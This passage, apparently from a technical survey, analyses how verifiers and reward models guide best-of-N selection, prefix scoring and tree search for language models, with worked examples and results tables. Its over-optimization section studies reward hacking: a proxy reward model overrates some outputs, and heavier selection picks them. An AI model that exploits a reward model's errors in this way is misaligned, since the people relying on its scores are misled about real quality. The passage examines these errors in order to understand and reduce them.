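Since half of all outputs are right, the first verifier's ranking consists of a top group of right outputs (45% of the total), then the wrong outputs (50%), then the remaining right ones (5%). Best-of-N succeeds if at least one sample comes from the top group, or if all N come from the bottom group. The second verifier's ranking has a small top group of wrong outputs (5%), then the right outputs (50%), then the remaining wrong ones (45%). Here best-of-N succeeds only if no sample comes from the top group and at least one comes from the middle. The success rates are

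$$
P_1 = 1 - 0.55^N + 0.05^N, \qquad P_2 = 0.95^N - 0.45^N
$$

In the second formula, $0.95^N$ is the chance that none of the samples come from the top group, and $0.45^N$ is the chance that they all come from the bottom group. The last column below shows the results of setting a threshold on the second verifier's scores, just below those of the correct outputs, and picking at random among the outputs that pass.

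| N | Coverage | First verifier, top score | Second verifier, top score | Second verifier, random choice above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 4 | 94% | 91% | 77% | 87% |
| 8 | over 99% | 99% | 66% | 91% |
| 16 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 44% | 91% |
| 64 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 4% | 91% |

The first verifier's mistakes hardly matter, because a right output with a low score does no harm as long as another right one ranks first. The second verifier's mistakes do more harm as N grows, because a wrong output from the top group is chosen whenever the samples include one. With 64 samples, the chance of that is 96%. From N = 14 on, choosing with this verifier is worse than returning a single sample unchecked.

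The two verifiers are equally good at N = 2, and this is no coincidence. Two samples are both right with probability $p^2$. With probability $2p(1-p)$ one is right and one is wrong, and then the right one wins with probability equal to the AUROC:

$$
P(N=2) = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\cdot\text{AUROC}
$$

For a given problem, pairwise accuracy therefore determines the result of best-of-two exactly. With more samples, the result depends increasingly on which outputs get the highest scores. A higher AUROC only means that errors become common at a larger N. If the second verifier ranked only 1% of wrong outputs above the correct ones, its AUROC would be 0.99, and it would choose correctly 96% of the time at N = 8 but 73% at N = 64.

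The last column of the table shows that the second verifier's scores contain useful information that best-of-N does not use. At the chosen threshold, this verifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.1, which gives a ceiling of 0.5/0.55, or 91%. In Iyengar's formal account, choosing at random among accepted outputs gives the average precision above the threshold, while choosing the top-scoring output gives, as N grows, the precision at the very top of the range. Either precision can be higher. Iyengar tested a score that combines the outputs of many weak verifiers. Picking the output with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, depending on N, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

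The same point can be read off the ROC curve, where the highest scores correspond to the part next to the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, the success of best-of-N depends only on $p$, N and this curve. If the curve starts at the origin with slope $m$, success approaches

$$
\frac{m\,p}{m\,p + (1-p)}
$$

as the number of samples grows. The slope is the ratio of TPR to FPR at a very strict threshold, so this is the precision formula applied to the highest scores. A slope of 9 gives a limit of 90% when $p = 0.5$ and 32% when $p = 0.05$. The first verifier's curve begins at a TPR of 0.9 with no false positives, so its limit is 100%. The second verifier's curve runs along the bottom, with a TPR of 0 until the FPR reaches 0.1. Its slope at the origin is therefore 0, and so is its limit.

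Results with few samples depend mostly on the end of the ROC curve where the threshold is lenient. Dorner and colleagues prove that these results generally can't predict results with many samples. For any record of accuracy up to some compute budget, accuracy would then rise to 100% with one verifier that fits the record and fall to zero with another. A concave ROC curve rules out a decline, but the record may still fit both perfect accuracy and no further improvement. The researchers confirmed the general pattern with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH500. On one GSM8K question with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, verifiers that performed similarly with few samples diverged clearly with many.

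Forecasts of real results are just as sensitive to the top scores. Iyengar fitted score distributions to a small sample of the software agent's patches and used them to predict success when choosing the highest-scoring patch. The forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for extending a curve through the early results. Replacing the observed tails with those of a normal distribution turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate.

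Statisticians who study ranking have long had a measure for this situation, the truncated AUC proposed in *Ranking the best instances*. It counts only the part of the ROC curve for a chosen share of top-ranked items. For best-of-N, a natural choice would be roughly the top $1/N$ of the policy's outputs, since the winner usually comes from there. Checking that region takes many outputs per problem. At N = 64 it contains about 1.6% of the outputs, so a test with ten outputs per problem would include few of them.

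Rescaling the scores doesn't change which output best-of-N picks if the outputs to each prompt stay in the same order, even if the scores become much better as probabilities. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report that a better-calibrated verifier improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% relative to strong baselines on hard maths benchmarks. Their verifier uses the internal states behind all the candidate answers together, instead of scoring each in isolation, so it can take account of agreement between them. The gain in selection must come from this extra information changing the order. Better calibration helps more directly in deciding when to stop generating, because that decision compares a score with a fixed threshold.

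### Over-optimization

The second verifier's success rate rises to 77% at N = 4 and then falls, while the score of the chosen output keeps rising. This is the simplest form of over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured over-optimization systematically for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then used a proxy's scores to select outputs or train a language model, and measured the quality of the results with the gold model.

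To compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, they measured how far each method moved the outputs away from the original policy. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-N it is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, whatever the reward model. Writing $d$ for its square root, they fitted the gold reward gained by best-of-N with the curve

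$$
R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)
$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, including its size and the amount of training data. The gold reward rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows slowly with N, the decline can take a long time to appear. If the peak were at N = 8, where $d$ is about 1.1, the gain would disappear at about N = 335.

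These curves were influential, but they describe one experimental set-up from 2022, and the gold model was itself a reward model with its own errors. They also left the effect of the amount of preference data without a clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address this with a newer version of the experiment. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and labels up to 300,000 comparisons, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

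$$
\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}
$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. The formula fits their measurements closely, for best-of-N as well as for a second method of optimization.

When data are the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about a quarter. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the original policy brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. The theory behind the formula treats the quality of each response as independent of every other, so comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to new responses, which makes the formula's close fit more surprising than the theory alone would suggest.

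Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall without assuming a particular curve. They measure a reward model's quality by $\varepsilon$, the root mean squared difference between its scores and the true rewards on the policy's own outputs. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall of best-of-N against a better comparison policy is at most

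$$
\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}
$$

Here $C$ is large if the comparison policy favours outputs that the original policy rarely writes. (Huang and colleagues call this quantity "coverage", in the same sense as Mukherjee and colleagues, but it is not the coverage defined above.) For a comparison policy that samples only the original policy's correct outputs, $C$ is $1/p$. As the number of samples grows, the first term falls because a good output is more likely to appear, and the second rises because the reward model is more likely to badly overrate one of the samples.

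The average error can be small even when such outputs exist. A reward model with $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ could score every output perfectly except for one in a thousand, which is wrong but gets the top score of 1. Ten samples include such an output about 1% of the time, and a thousand samples include one 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall does grow with N in this way in some cases. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the second term disappears and more samples can only help. But $\varepsilon$ need not be zero for more samples to only help, because halving every score would make $\varepsilon$ large without changing any choice. The bound can therefore be far too pessimistic about a reward model that ranks outputs well but scores them on an unusual scale.

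In best-of-N, N controls both how many outputs are sampled and how strongly the choice favours the highest scores. InferenceTimePessimism, a method from Huang and colleagues, separates the two. It computes a cut-off from the scores of the N samples, never returns an output that scores below it, and chooses among the rest with probabilities that increase with how far each score is above the cut-off. A separate setting determines how low the cut-off is. An overrated output then has only a moderate advantage over outputs with slightly lower scores, and the guaranteed level of performance doesn't fall as N increases.

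They compared the two methods using Phi-3-Mini as the policy and 8,192 samples per problem. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the policy without selection:

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
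| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With OASST on GSM8K, choosing the best of 8,192 outputs gave lower accuracy than the policy alone, although accuracy had risen at smaller values of N. With the other three reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 still improved on the policy. Many of the differences between best-of-N and the pessimistic method are within the margin of error, and the comparison favours the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues used its best setting in each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that best-of-N does well here because the tasks have only right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that it is close to optimal for such tasks if N is chosen well. The best reward model also depended on the task. Armo-RM was slightly ahead of Llama-RM on GSM8K, but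 on MATH its gain under best-of-N was only about half of Llama-RM's.

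## Scoring outputs that are not finished

Steering generation requires ranking candidate next steps before the output is finished, whereas best-of-N ranks complete outputs. A step is good if the policy goes on to finish well from there, so the score of a prefix has to predict how well the policy will finish.

### Value and correctness

The *value* of a prefix is the chance that a given policy, continuing from it, reaches a right final output. For a prompt $x$, a prefix $y_{1:t}$ and a policy $\pi$,

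$$
V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:t}) = \Pr\big(\text{final output is right} \mid x,\; y_{1:t},\; \pi \text{ writes the rest}\big)
$$

Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a particular policy is to reach a correct answer from a partial solution. But a mathematician can judge whether the steps so far are correct without knowing which policy will continue.

Suppose a policy proposes two first steps for a problem. Step X is correct, but it leads to a long algebraic derivation that the policy usually gets wrong, so the policy finishes correctly only 20% of the time. Step Y contains an arithmetic slip but takes a shorter route. The policy usually corrects the slip when it checks its work, and it finishes correctly 60% of the time. A perfect judge of step correctness would pick X, reducing the policy's success rate from 60% to 20%.

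A second policy might be good at algebra but rarely check its work:

| | After step X (correct) | After step Y (contains a slip) |
|---|---|---|
| First policy | 20% | 60% |
| Second policy | 80% | 15% |

The two steps are identical in both rows, so a step's value depends on the policy as well as the text. A reward model that perfectly predicts the first policy's results would steer the second policy to the wrong step. Correctness labels avoid this problem, which is an advantage when one reward model has to guide several policies.

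In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) favor scoring steps by value. They argue that step scores should help the policy reach the right answer, and that the policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. This argument is weaker when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof. A developer can then define success as a fully correct proof instead of a right final answer. Under that definition, a partial solution that contains an error would have a lower value if the policy tends to leave the error uncorrected.

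A prefix's value also depends on what the developer does next. If the first policy writes eight completions from the chosen prefix and a perfect verifier selects among them, the success rate is 83% after X and over 99% after Y, so the choice of prefix matters less than it did with a single completion. A forecast should therefore predict the result of the whole procedure, including any later guidance.

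### Prefix scores from a model trained on full outputs

The easiest way to score a prefix is to run an ordinary reward model on it. ARGS, a 2024 method for steering a frozen language model, does this at every token. It appends each of the language model's most likely next tokens to the prefix, scores the result with the reward model, and adds that score, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, to the token's log-probability.

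Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses may assign any score to a prefix, because the loss contains only the scores of the two finished responses. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that prefix scores mean anything. A response's score can be thought of as a running total to which each token adds some amount. Training constrains only the total at the last token, and infinitely many sequences of amounts add up to the same total.

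Take two three-token responses, A and B, where labelers prefer A. Three reward models give them these scores after each token:

| Running scores for A | Running scores for B | Loss on the pair | Chance that guided sampling starts with A's first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.127 | 50% |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | −1, −0.5, 0 | 0.127 | 88% |
| −2, 0, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.127 | 2% |

The last column assumes the policy gives each first token a probability of one half and $\beta = 1$. All three models rank the finished responses correctly and have the same loss, so neither the training nor a benchmark of full responses distinguishes them. But the second model steers generation well, while the third almost always steers it towards the worse response. The first resembles an example in the paper in which every prefix scores zero, so guidance has no effect until the last token.

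The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network could still do better, since a prefix looks much like a short response. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries, cut to four lengths. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full pairs but only 43% to 50% of the truncated ones. This is weak evidence, because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

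A much larger test gave a similar result. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models from seven base models and tested them on held-out preference pairs. They ranked 84% to 94% of pairs correctly on full responses, but only 48% to 60% when given just the first half of each response, with the two largest models at the top of that range. Models trained differently on the same data reached almost 89% on the first halves, so the first halves do contain useful information.

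Steering with such scores can still help. On a Reddit summarization task, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57, according to a separate reward model. On English-German translation, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, but that difference is within the margin of error.

### Giving prefixes the label of the full output

The obvious fix is to train the reward model on prefixes too. Rashid and colleagues propose a method, PARGS, that gives each prefix the label of its full response. If labelers preferred response $y_c$ to $y_r$, PARGS also uses the same Bradley-Terry loss to train the reward model to score the first $i$ tokens of $y_c$ above the first $i$ tokens of $y_r$.

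Labeling prefixes by which full response was preferred can be unfair for a single pair, since the rejected response may have started better and gone wrong in its last sentence, but this averages out over many pairs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that a full response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. This probability assumes that the "policy" completing the prefixes is whatever mixture of models and people wrote the dataset.

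On the summarization task, PARGS reached an average reward of 2.06 and ARGS reached 1.57 when both used greedy decoding. Sampling raised PARGS's average to 2.36. On a dialogue task, the two methods were too close to tell apart.

A year later, many of the same researchers proved that inherited labels have a flaw of their own. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, construct a dataset with four responses and three comparisons. To make it concrete, suppose the prompt asks for a proof. Three responses begin "By induction", and one of them is the best proof of all while the other two are poor. The fourth begins "By contradiction" and is decent. The dataset records that the best proof beat the decent one, and that the decent one beat each of the poor ones. "By induction" therefore won one comparison out of three against "By contradiction". The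 trained scores satisfy

$$
\sigma\big(r(\text{induction}) - r(\text{contradiction})\big) = \tfrac{1}{3}
$$

so "By induction" scores about 0.69 lower, even though only that prefix leads to the best proof. The score reflects how often the dataset continues a prefix badly as well as how good its endings can be.

The 2025 paper proves the same for *controlled decoding*, which trains prefix scores to predict the average reward when the policy completes the prefix. In the example, one prefix leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability, so its average is 0. Another prefix always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled decoding therefore prefers the second prefix, although the best response, with a reward of 6, starts with the first.

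Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens after the choice. If the policy continues without guidance, an average of 4 is better than an average of 0, and the forecast is right. If guidance continues and takes the better branch with probability $q$, the first prefix is worth $6q - 6(1-q) = 12q - 6$, which exceeds 4 only when $q$ is above 5/6. The counterexamples therefore show that these methods underrate a prefix when later guidance is very reliable, but they show much less when guidance is less reliable.

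Rashid and colleagues aim for the reliable case. Their method, FaRMA, trains the score of each prefix to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions:

$$
r(x, y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1}} r(x, y_{1:i+1})
$$

Repeating this passes the score of the best full ending back to the start of the response. They prove that, with unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, no other prefix scores above a prefix of the best response. The guarantee allows ties, which could be common for problems with a right answer, because even a badly wrong prefix has some continuation that corrects the mistake and solves the problem. Taking a maximum over learned scores also favours whichever extension the model overrates.

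In a summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 1.15 for controlled decoding. On dialogue, the difference between FaRMA (1.80) and PARGS (1.63) was within the margin of error. FaRMA also has a different architecture from the other two, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain comes from aiming at the best ending.

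*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) avoids arbitrary prefix scores in another way. Its reward model is a language model, and a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under that model. Probabilities must add up to one, which ties the scores of prefixes to those of full responses. If the only possible responses are "a b", "a c" and "d e", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the first token "a" must have a probability of 0.7. Real preference data cover only a tiny share of possible responses, so the reward model still has to generalize. Xu and colleagues report that GenARM clearly outperformed earlier steering methods and matched DPO, which trains the policy itself.

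### Rewarding progress

Value forecasts have a weakness when a search keeps several prefixes at once. The value of a prefix combines how promising the situation already was with how much the latest step helped. Setlur and colleagues propose scoring the second part separately. Their *progress* reward, which RL researchers call the advantage, is the change in value that a step brings:

$$
A^{\mu}(x, y_{1:t}) = V^{\mu}(x, y_{1:t}) - V^{\mu}(x, y_{1:t-1})
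$$

In one example from Setlur and colleagues, a step from the first of two prefixes lowers the chance of success by 5 points, and a step from the second raises it by 20. If the values move from 0.60 to 0.55 and from 0.30 to 0.50, a search that ranks by value and can keep only one prefix keeps the first. Setlur and colleagues instead add $\alpha$ times the progress (the change in value) to the value, which favours the second prefix when $\alpha$ is above 0.2. The first would still be the better choice if the policy had to finish immediately from one of them. The argument for including progress is that a search with several steps left should keep exploring routes that are improving.

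The policy $\mu$ in the formula need not be the policy that the scores will guide. Setlur and colleagues call it the *prover* and argue that it should be a different policy. A very weak prover fails from every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from every prefix, so in both cases progress is close to zero and says nothing about the step. A convenient family of provers consists of the guided policy with best-of-K selection, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^K$ if the selection is perfect. Take two candidate steps after which the policy alone succeeds 5% and 15% of the time:

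| K | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 4 | 19% | 48% | 29 points |
| 32 | 81% | 99% | 19 points |
| 128 | almost 100% | 100% | 0.1 points |

With exact values, none of these provers would change which of the two steps ranks higher, because the formula always rises with $V$. They do change the size of the gap, which affects the sum of value and progress. A larger gap should also be easier for a learned model to detect. The best K depends on the difficulty. For steps with success rates of 40% and 60%, going from K = 1 to K = 4 shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 10.

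In Setlur and colleagues' theory, the prover must separate the policy's candidate steps clearly, but its ratings of those steps must also not differ too much from the policy's. The second policy in the X and Y example would separate the two steps very clearly but favor the one that is wrong for the first policy. A weaker prover can be better than a stronger one. When Setlur and colleagues guided a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion-parameter version was a better prover than the larger model itself.

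They trained models to predict progress and tested them on the MATH benchmark with three sizes of Gemma. Beam search using value plus progress was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model, but that comparison changes both the search procedure and the scores. When both methods used beam search, adding progress let the 9-billion-parameter policy match the accuracy of value alone with about an eighth of the compute. For the smallest policy, a best-of-4 prover gave better results than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

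### Training every prefix to predict the final score

Progress rewards need a separate supply of completions, but Nikulkov's *temporally coherent reward modeling* (TCRM) gets forecasts from ordinary preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two penalties. The first is the squared difference between each token's score and the response's final score, and the second is the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. Both penalties adjust only the earlier score, so that the final score doesn't drift towards the forecasts.

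The squared penalty makes the prefix score an average of the final scores of responses that share the prefix. If four such responses score 4, 4, 4 and 0, the number with the smallest mean squared difference from those scores is 3. The second penalty reaches the same result one token at a time, since the best prediction at each token is the average of the best predictions at the next. The result is a value function as defined above, except that it predicts the reward model's own final score, including its errors, and assumes that the rest of the response will resemble the training data.

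The table gives pairwise accuracy on full responses and on their first halves:

| Base model | Standard, full | Standard, half | TCRM, full | TCRM, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |

Accuracy on full responses hardly changes, so a benchmark of finished outputs would give the two kinds of reward model about the same score. Accuracy on first halves improves a lot for the bigger models but only a little for Qwen3-1.7B. With Qwen3-1.7B, a DPO-style reward model did better on first halves (75.3%) but worse on full responses (79.8%). With Llama 3.1 8B and only the first penalty, raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on full responses from 92.7% to 88.3%.

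High accuracy halfway through a response doesn't prove that a score can steer generation. The test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, and if preferred responses there tend to have a recognizable style, a model could identify them early without predicting how they will turn out. Steering also requires comparing candidates that differ only in their last step or token, which is much harder than telling two separate responses apart. When Nikulkov trained TCRM on maths solutions labelled only by their final answers, it scored an average F1 of 44.9% on ProcessBench, slightly above the best comparable method (43.2%) but far below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (78.3%), which had step labels.

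### Combining correctness with later steps

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) starts from the observation that an error need not be permanent. Its reward model, RSP, tracks the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step $t$. For each step it predicts a *break* probability $b_t$, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability $c_t$, that it fixes reasoning that was invalid:

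$$
p_t = p_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,c_t
$$

Suppose the solver in the cookie problem writes 8 × 12 = 98 and $p_t$ drops to 0.05. The next step reads "Wait, 8 × 12 is 96", with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90. The score recovers to 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.90. Multiplying separate step scores instead would keep the whole solution's score below 0.05.

The chain of updates also lets RSP learn from final-answer labels, because the last $p_t$ depends on every earlier step. The main version used a fifth of the step-labelled solutions in PRM800K and three times as many solutions with only an outcome label. RSP probably learns about repairs mainly from the outcome labels, since annotation in PRM800K stops at the first error. In beam search, RSP improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 5.6% on average, but its newer base model may account for part of the gain.

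RSP still doesn't predict whether the policy will correct a mistake. Its score should be low immediately after the mistake in step Y, and it rises only once the policy has written the correction. A perfect RSP would therefore pick step X, as a perfect judge of correctness does. RSP helps later in the solution, because it can recognize a prefix in which the mistake has been corrected.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use one model to score correctness and another for the forecast. They note that a policy can restate the problem or list its constraints indefinitely without making an error. Suppose a restatement scores 0.99 for correctness and 0.10 for the forecast, while a useful step scores 0.90 and 0.50. The restatement would win on correctness alone. Their method (VGSC) multiplies the two scores, which gives about 0.10 for the restatement and 0.45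 for the useful step. It accepts a proposed step with a probability equal to this product raised to a power that sets the strength of the guidance. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring higher products. It generates several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer.

Multiplying a step's correctness score by its value, the estimated chance that it leads to a right answer, penalizes an error twice, because an error lowers the correctness score and usually the value as well. Suppose step X scores 0.95 for correctness and 0.20 for value, while step Y scores 0.10 and 0.60. The products are 0.19 and 0.06, so the method would accept X about three times as often, although Y is three times as likely to lead to a right answer. The value mainly helps to choose among steps that are all correct.

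Fadeeva and colleagues prove that accepted steps follow the intended distribution exactly when the two scores are exact, and that only the fallback introduces bias. The fallback was used for about 46% of steps at the weakest guidance setting they report, although they describe it as relatively infrequent. Across five benchmarks of maths, science, common sense and logic, VGSC had higher average accuracy than weighted voting and beam search, and the policy generated fewer tokens.

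### Finishing the output before scoring the step

The last remedy is to have the policy complete each candidate, so that the reward model can score it using the steps that actually follow instead of a forecast. GPRM, the process reward model from Zhang and colleagues, scores each step using its own earlier verdicts and all the later steps. With the later steps included, it flagged the wrong step as the first error in 15.7% of cases, down from 37.6%, largely because it no longer penalized detours that later proved useful. In a greedy step-by-step search with a budget of eight, GPRM improved on strong baselines by 5.6 points.

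In best-of-N, the solutions are already finished, so the later steps need no extra generation, but during steering they have to be generated for each candidate. For a ten-step solution with eight candidates per step, an ordinary search generates 80 steps. Completing every candidate once raises this to 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 steps. A single completion is also a noisy estimate of value, because after step Y the first policy would still reach a wrong answer 40% of the time. If candidates were completed at every token, with ten candidates per token, a 100-token response would require about 50,000 generated tokens, which is why Xu and colleagues train a model to score next tokens directly.

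The other methods move the cost into training or reduce it:

| Method | Extra data for training | Work for each choice while generating |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | None | One reward-model call per candidate token, usually 10 |
| PARGS | Prefixes cut from existing pairs | The same as ARGS |
| FaRMA, GenARM | At most prefixes cut from existing pairs | One call for all candidate tokens together |
| Value plus progress | Several completions from every training prefix | Two scores per candidate step |
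| TCRM | None | One score per candidate |
| RSP | Final-answer labels, plus some step labels | One score per candidate step |
| VGSC | 10 completions from every training prefix | Two scores per proposed step, up to 5 proposals |
| GPRM | Written analyses of steps by a stronger model | A full completion and a written judgement per candidate step |

The number of reward model calls can be a misleading measure of compute, because the reward model may be much smaller than the policy. PARGS adds 4.3 times the policy's compute when it guides GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times when it guides Llama-2-7B with a reward model about a twentieth of the policy's size. Best-of-10 adds nine times the policy's compute in both cases. Rashid and colleagues generated 100 summaries in 2 minutes without guidance, 5 minutes with FaRMA and 31 minutes with PARGS.

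For methods that train on completions, the developer also has to decide how many completions to sample per prefix. Setlur and colleagues found that when they could generate only a little data, covering many different solutions with few completions per prefix worked better, and when they could generate more, sampling more completions per prefix did. Since value depends on the policy, a developer who changes the policy may have to generate new completions.

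## Search and revision with an imperfect guide

A search makes a series of choices, each of which determines what the policy writes next. Mistakes by the *guide*, the reward model that scores the prefixes, can therefore add up. The harm depends on what the search discards because of a low score and whether it can recover what it discarded.

### What each procedure discards

Uesato and colleagues used *greedy search*, a step-by-step procedure that keeps the highest-scoring of K candidates at each step and permanently drops the other K − 1. With six candidates per step, the search drops 50 candidates while building a ten-step solution. It finishes only one solution, so no later comparison can make up for a bad choice.

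*Beam search* keeps w prefixes. In each round, the policy proposes K next steps for each prefix, the guide scores all wK extended prefixes, and the search keeps the w with the highest scores and permanently drops the rest. With w = 4 and K = 6, it drops 20 of 24 prefixes in every round. At the end, the search uses the scores to choose one of the finished solutions. A good prefix can be lost even if its continuations score well, because another prefix's continuations may fill all four places.

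*Greedy best-first search* extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree in each round, however short, and stops at the first finished solution. It never deletes a prefix, but it may never return to those with low scores.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) relies mostly on the scores of finished solutions. In each round, the search:

1. walks down the tree from the prompt, choosing a branch at every fork;
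2. adds new steps where the walk ends;
3. has the policy complete the solution from there;
4. adds the finished solution's score to the running average of every prefix on the path.

A common rule is to choose the branch with the largest value of

$$
Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n}}
$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average score so far, $n$ is its number of visits, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose one branch averages 0.70 after 30 visits and its neighbour averages 0.55 after 3. With $c = 0.5$ the values are 0.87 and 1.09, so the search visits the neighbour next. A low score therefore delays a branch but doesn't remove it. The permanent loss comes when the budget runs out and the search has to return one solution.

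### How errors add up

Suppose a greedy search faces ten decisive steps, where a wrong choice can't be undone, and the guide keeps a good path 90% of the time at each. If its errors are independent, the search keeps a good path through all ten steps with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. If only three steps are decisive, the probability is $0.9^3$, or 73%. If the policy can instead repair half of the mistakes at each of the ten steps, each step is 95% safe and the probability is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%.

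To predict how a search will do, a developer therefore needs to know both the accuracy of single choices and how many choices are decisive, which varies with the task and the policy. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, looked for decisive steps in the failed runs of an agent that searches the web and uses other tools. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a PRM to flag steps where the agent's action scored below 0.45 and an alternative from a stronger model scored above 0.65. They then swapped in the alternative, let the agent finish the task by itself, and counted the step as critical if the run succeeded.

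Li and colleagues report that their method needs supervision at only about 16% of steps. But their PRM's scores alone gave 4,126 training pairs, of which 671 (also 16%) passed the check, so the figure may be a share of flagged steps, not all steps. Either way, most of the swaps with promising PRM scores did not rescue the run.

### How search finds overrated prefixes

A search also tends to select candidates that the guide overrates. A candidate can have the highest score because it is good or because its score is too high. If eight candidates are equally good and the guide's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.14 too high on average, even though the average error over all eight is zero.

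Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse this effect mathematically. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the right answer, and they treat its score as its true value plus a bias and random noise. As an illustration, if there is no bias and a viable prefix's true value is one standard deviation of the noise higher than that of each non-viable rival, it outscores a single rival 76% of the time. It comes first 55% of the time against three rivals and 26% of the time against 15.

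Adding candidates to a search can help or hurt. It raises the chance that at least one is viable, but also the chance that a large error in the reward model's scores puts a non-viable one at the top. A weak policy makes this problem worse because it writes fewer viable candidates and more non-viable ones. Best-of-N has a similar weakness as N grows, but a search repeats the selection at every step.

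Beam search gives some protection against the guide's scoring errors. A greedy search goes wrong if one non-viable prefix outscores every viable one, while a beam of width w loses all its viable prefixes only if at least w non-viable prefixes outscore every viable one. The protection is weaker when prefixes resemble each other, because a guide that overrates one will probably overrate similar ones too.

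Joo and Klabjan define viability too loosely for their argument. Almost any prefix containing a mistake can still lead to the right answer if the policy detects the mistake and starts again. Their conclusion that errors multiply with depth therefore applies best to policies that rarely correct themselves.

### An early estimate of the accuracy that search needs

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tried to measure how accurate a guide has to be. Their policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for the datasets Spider and Bird, the harder of the two, and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. They compared a form of MCTS with re-ranking (best-of-N).

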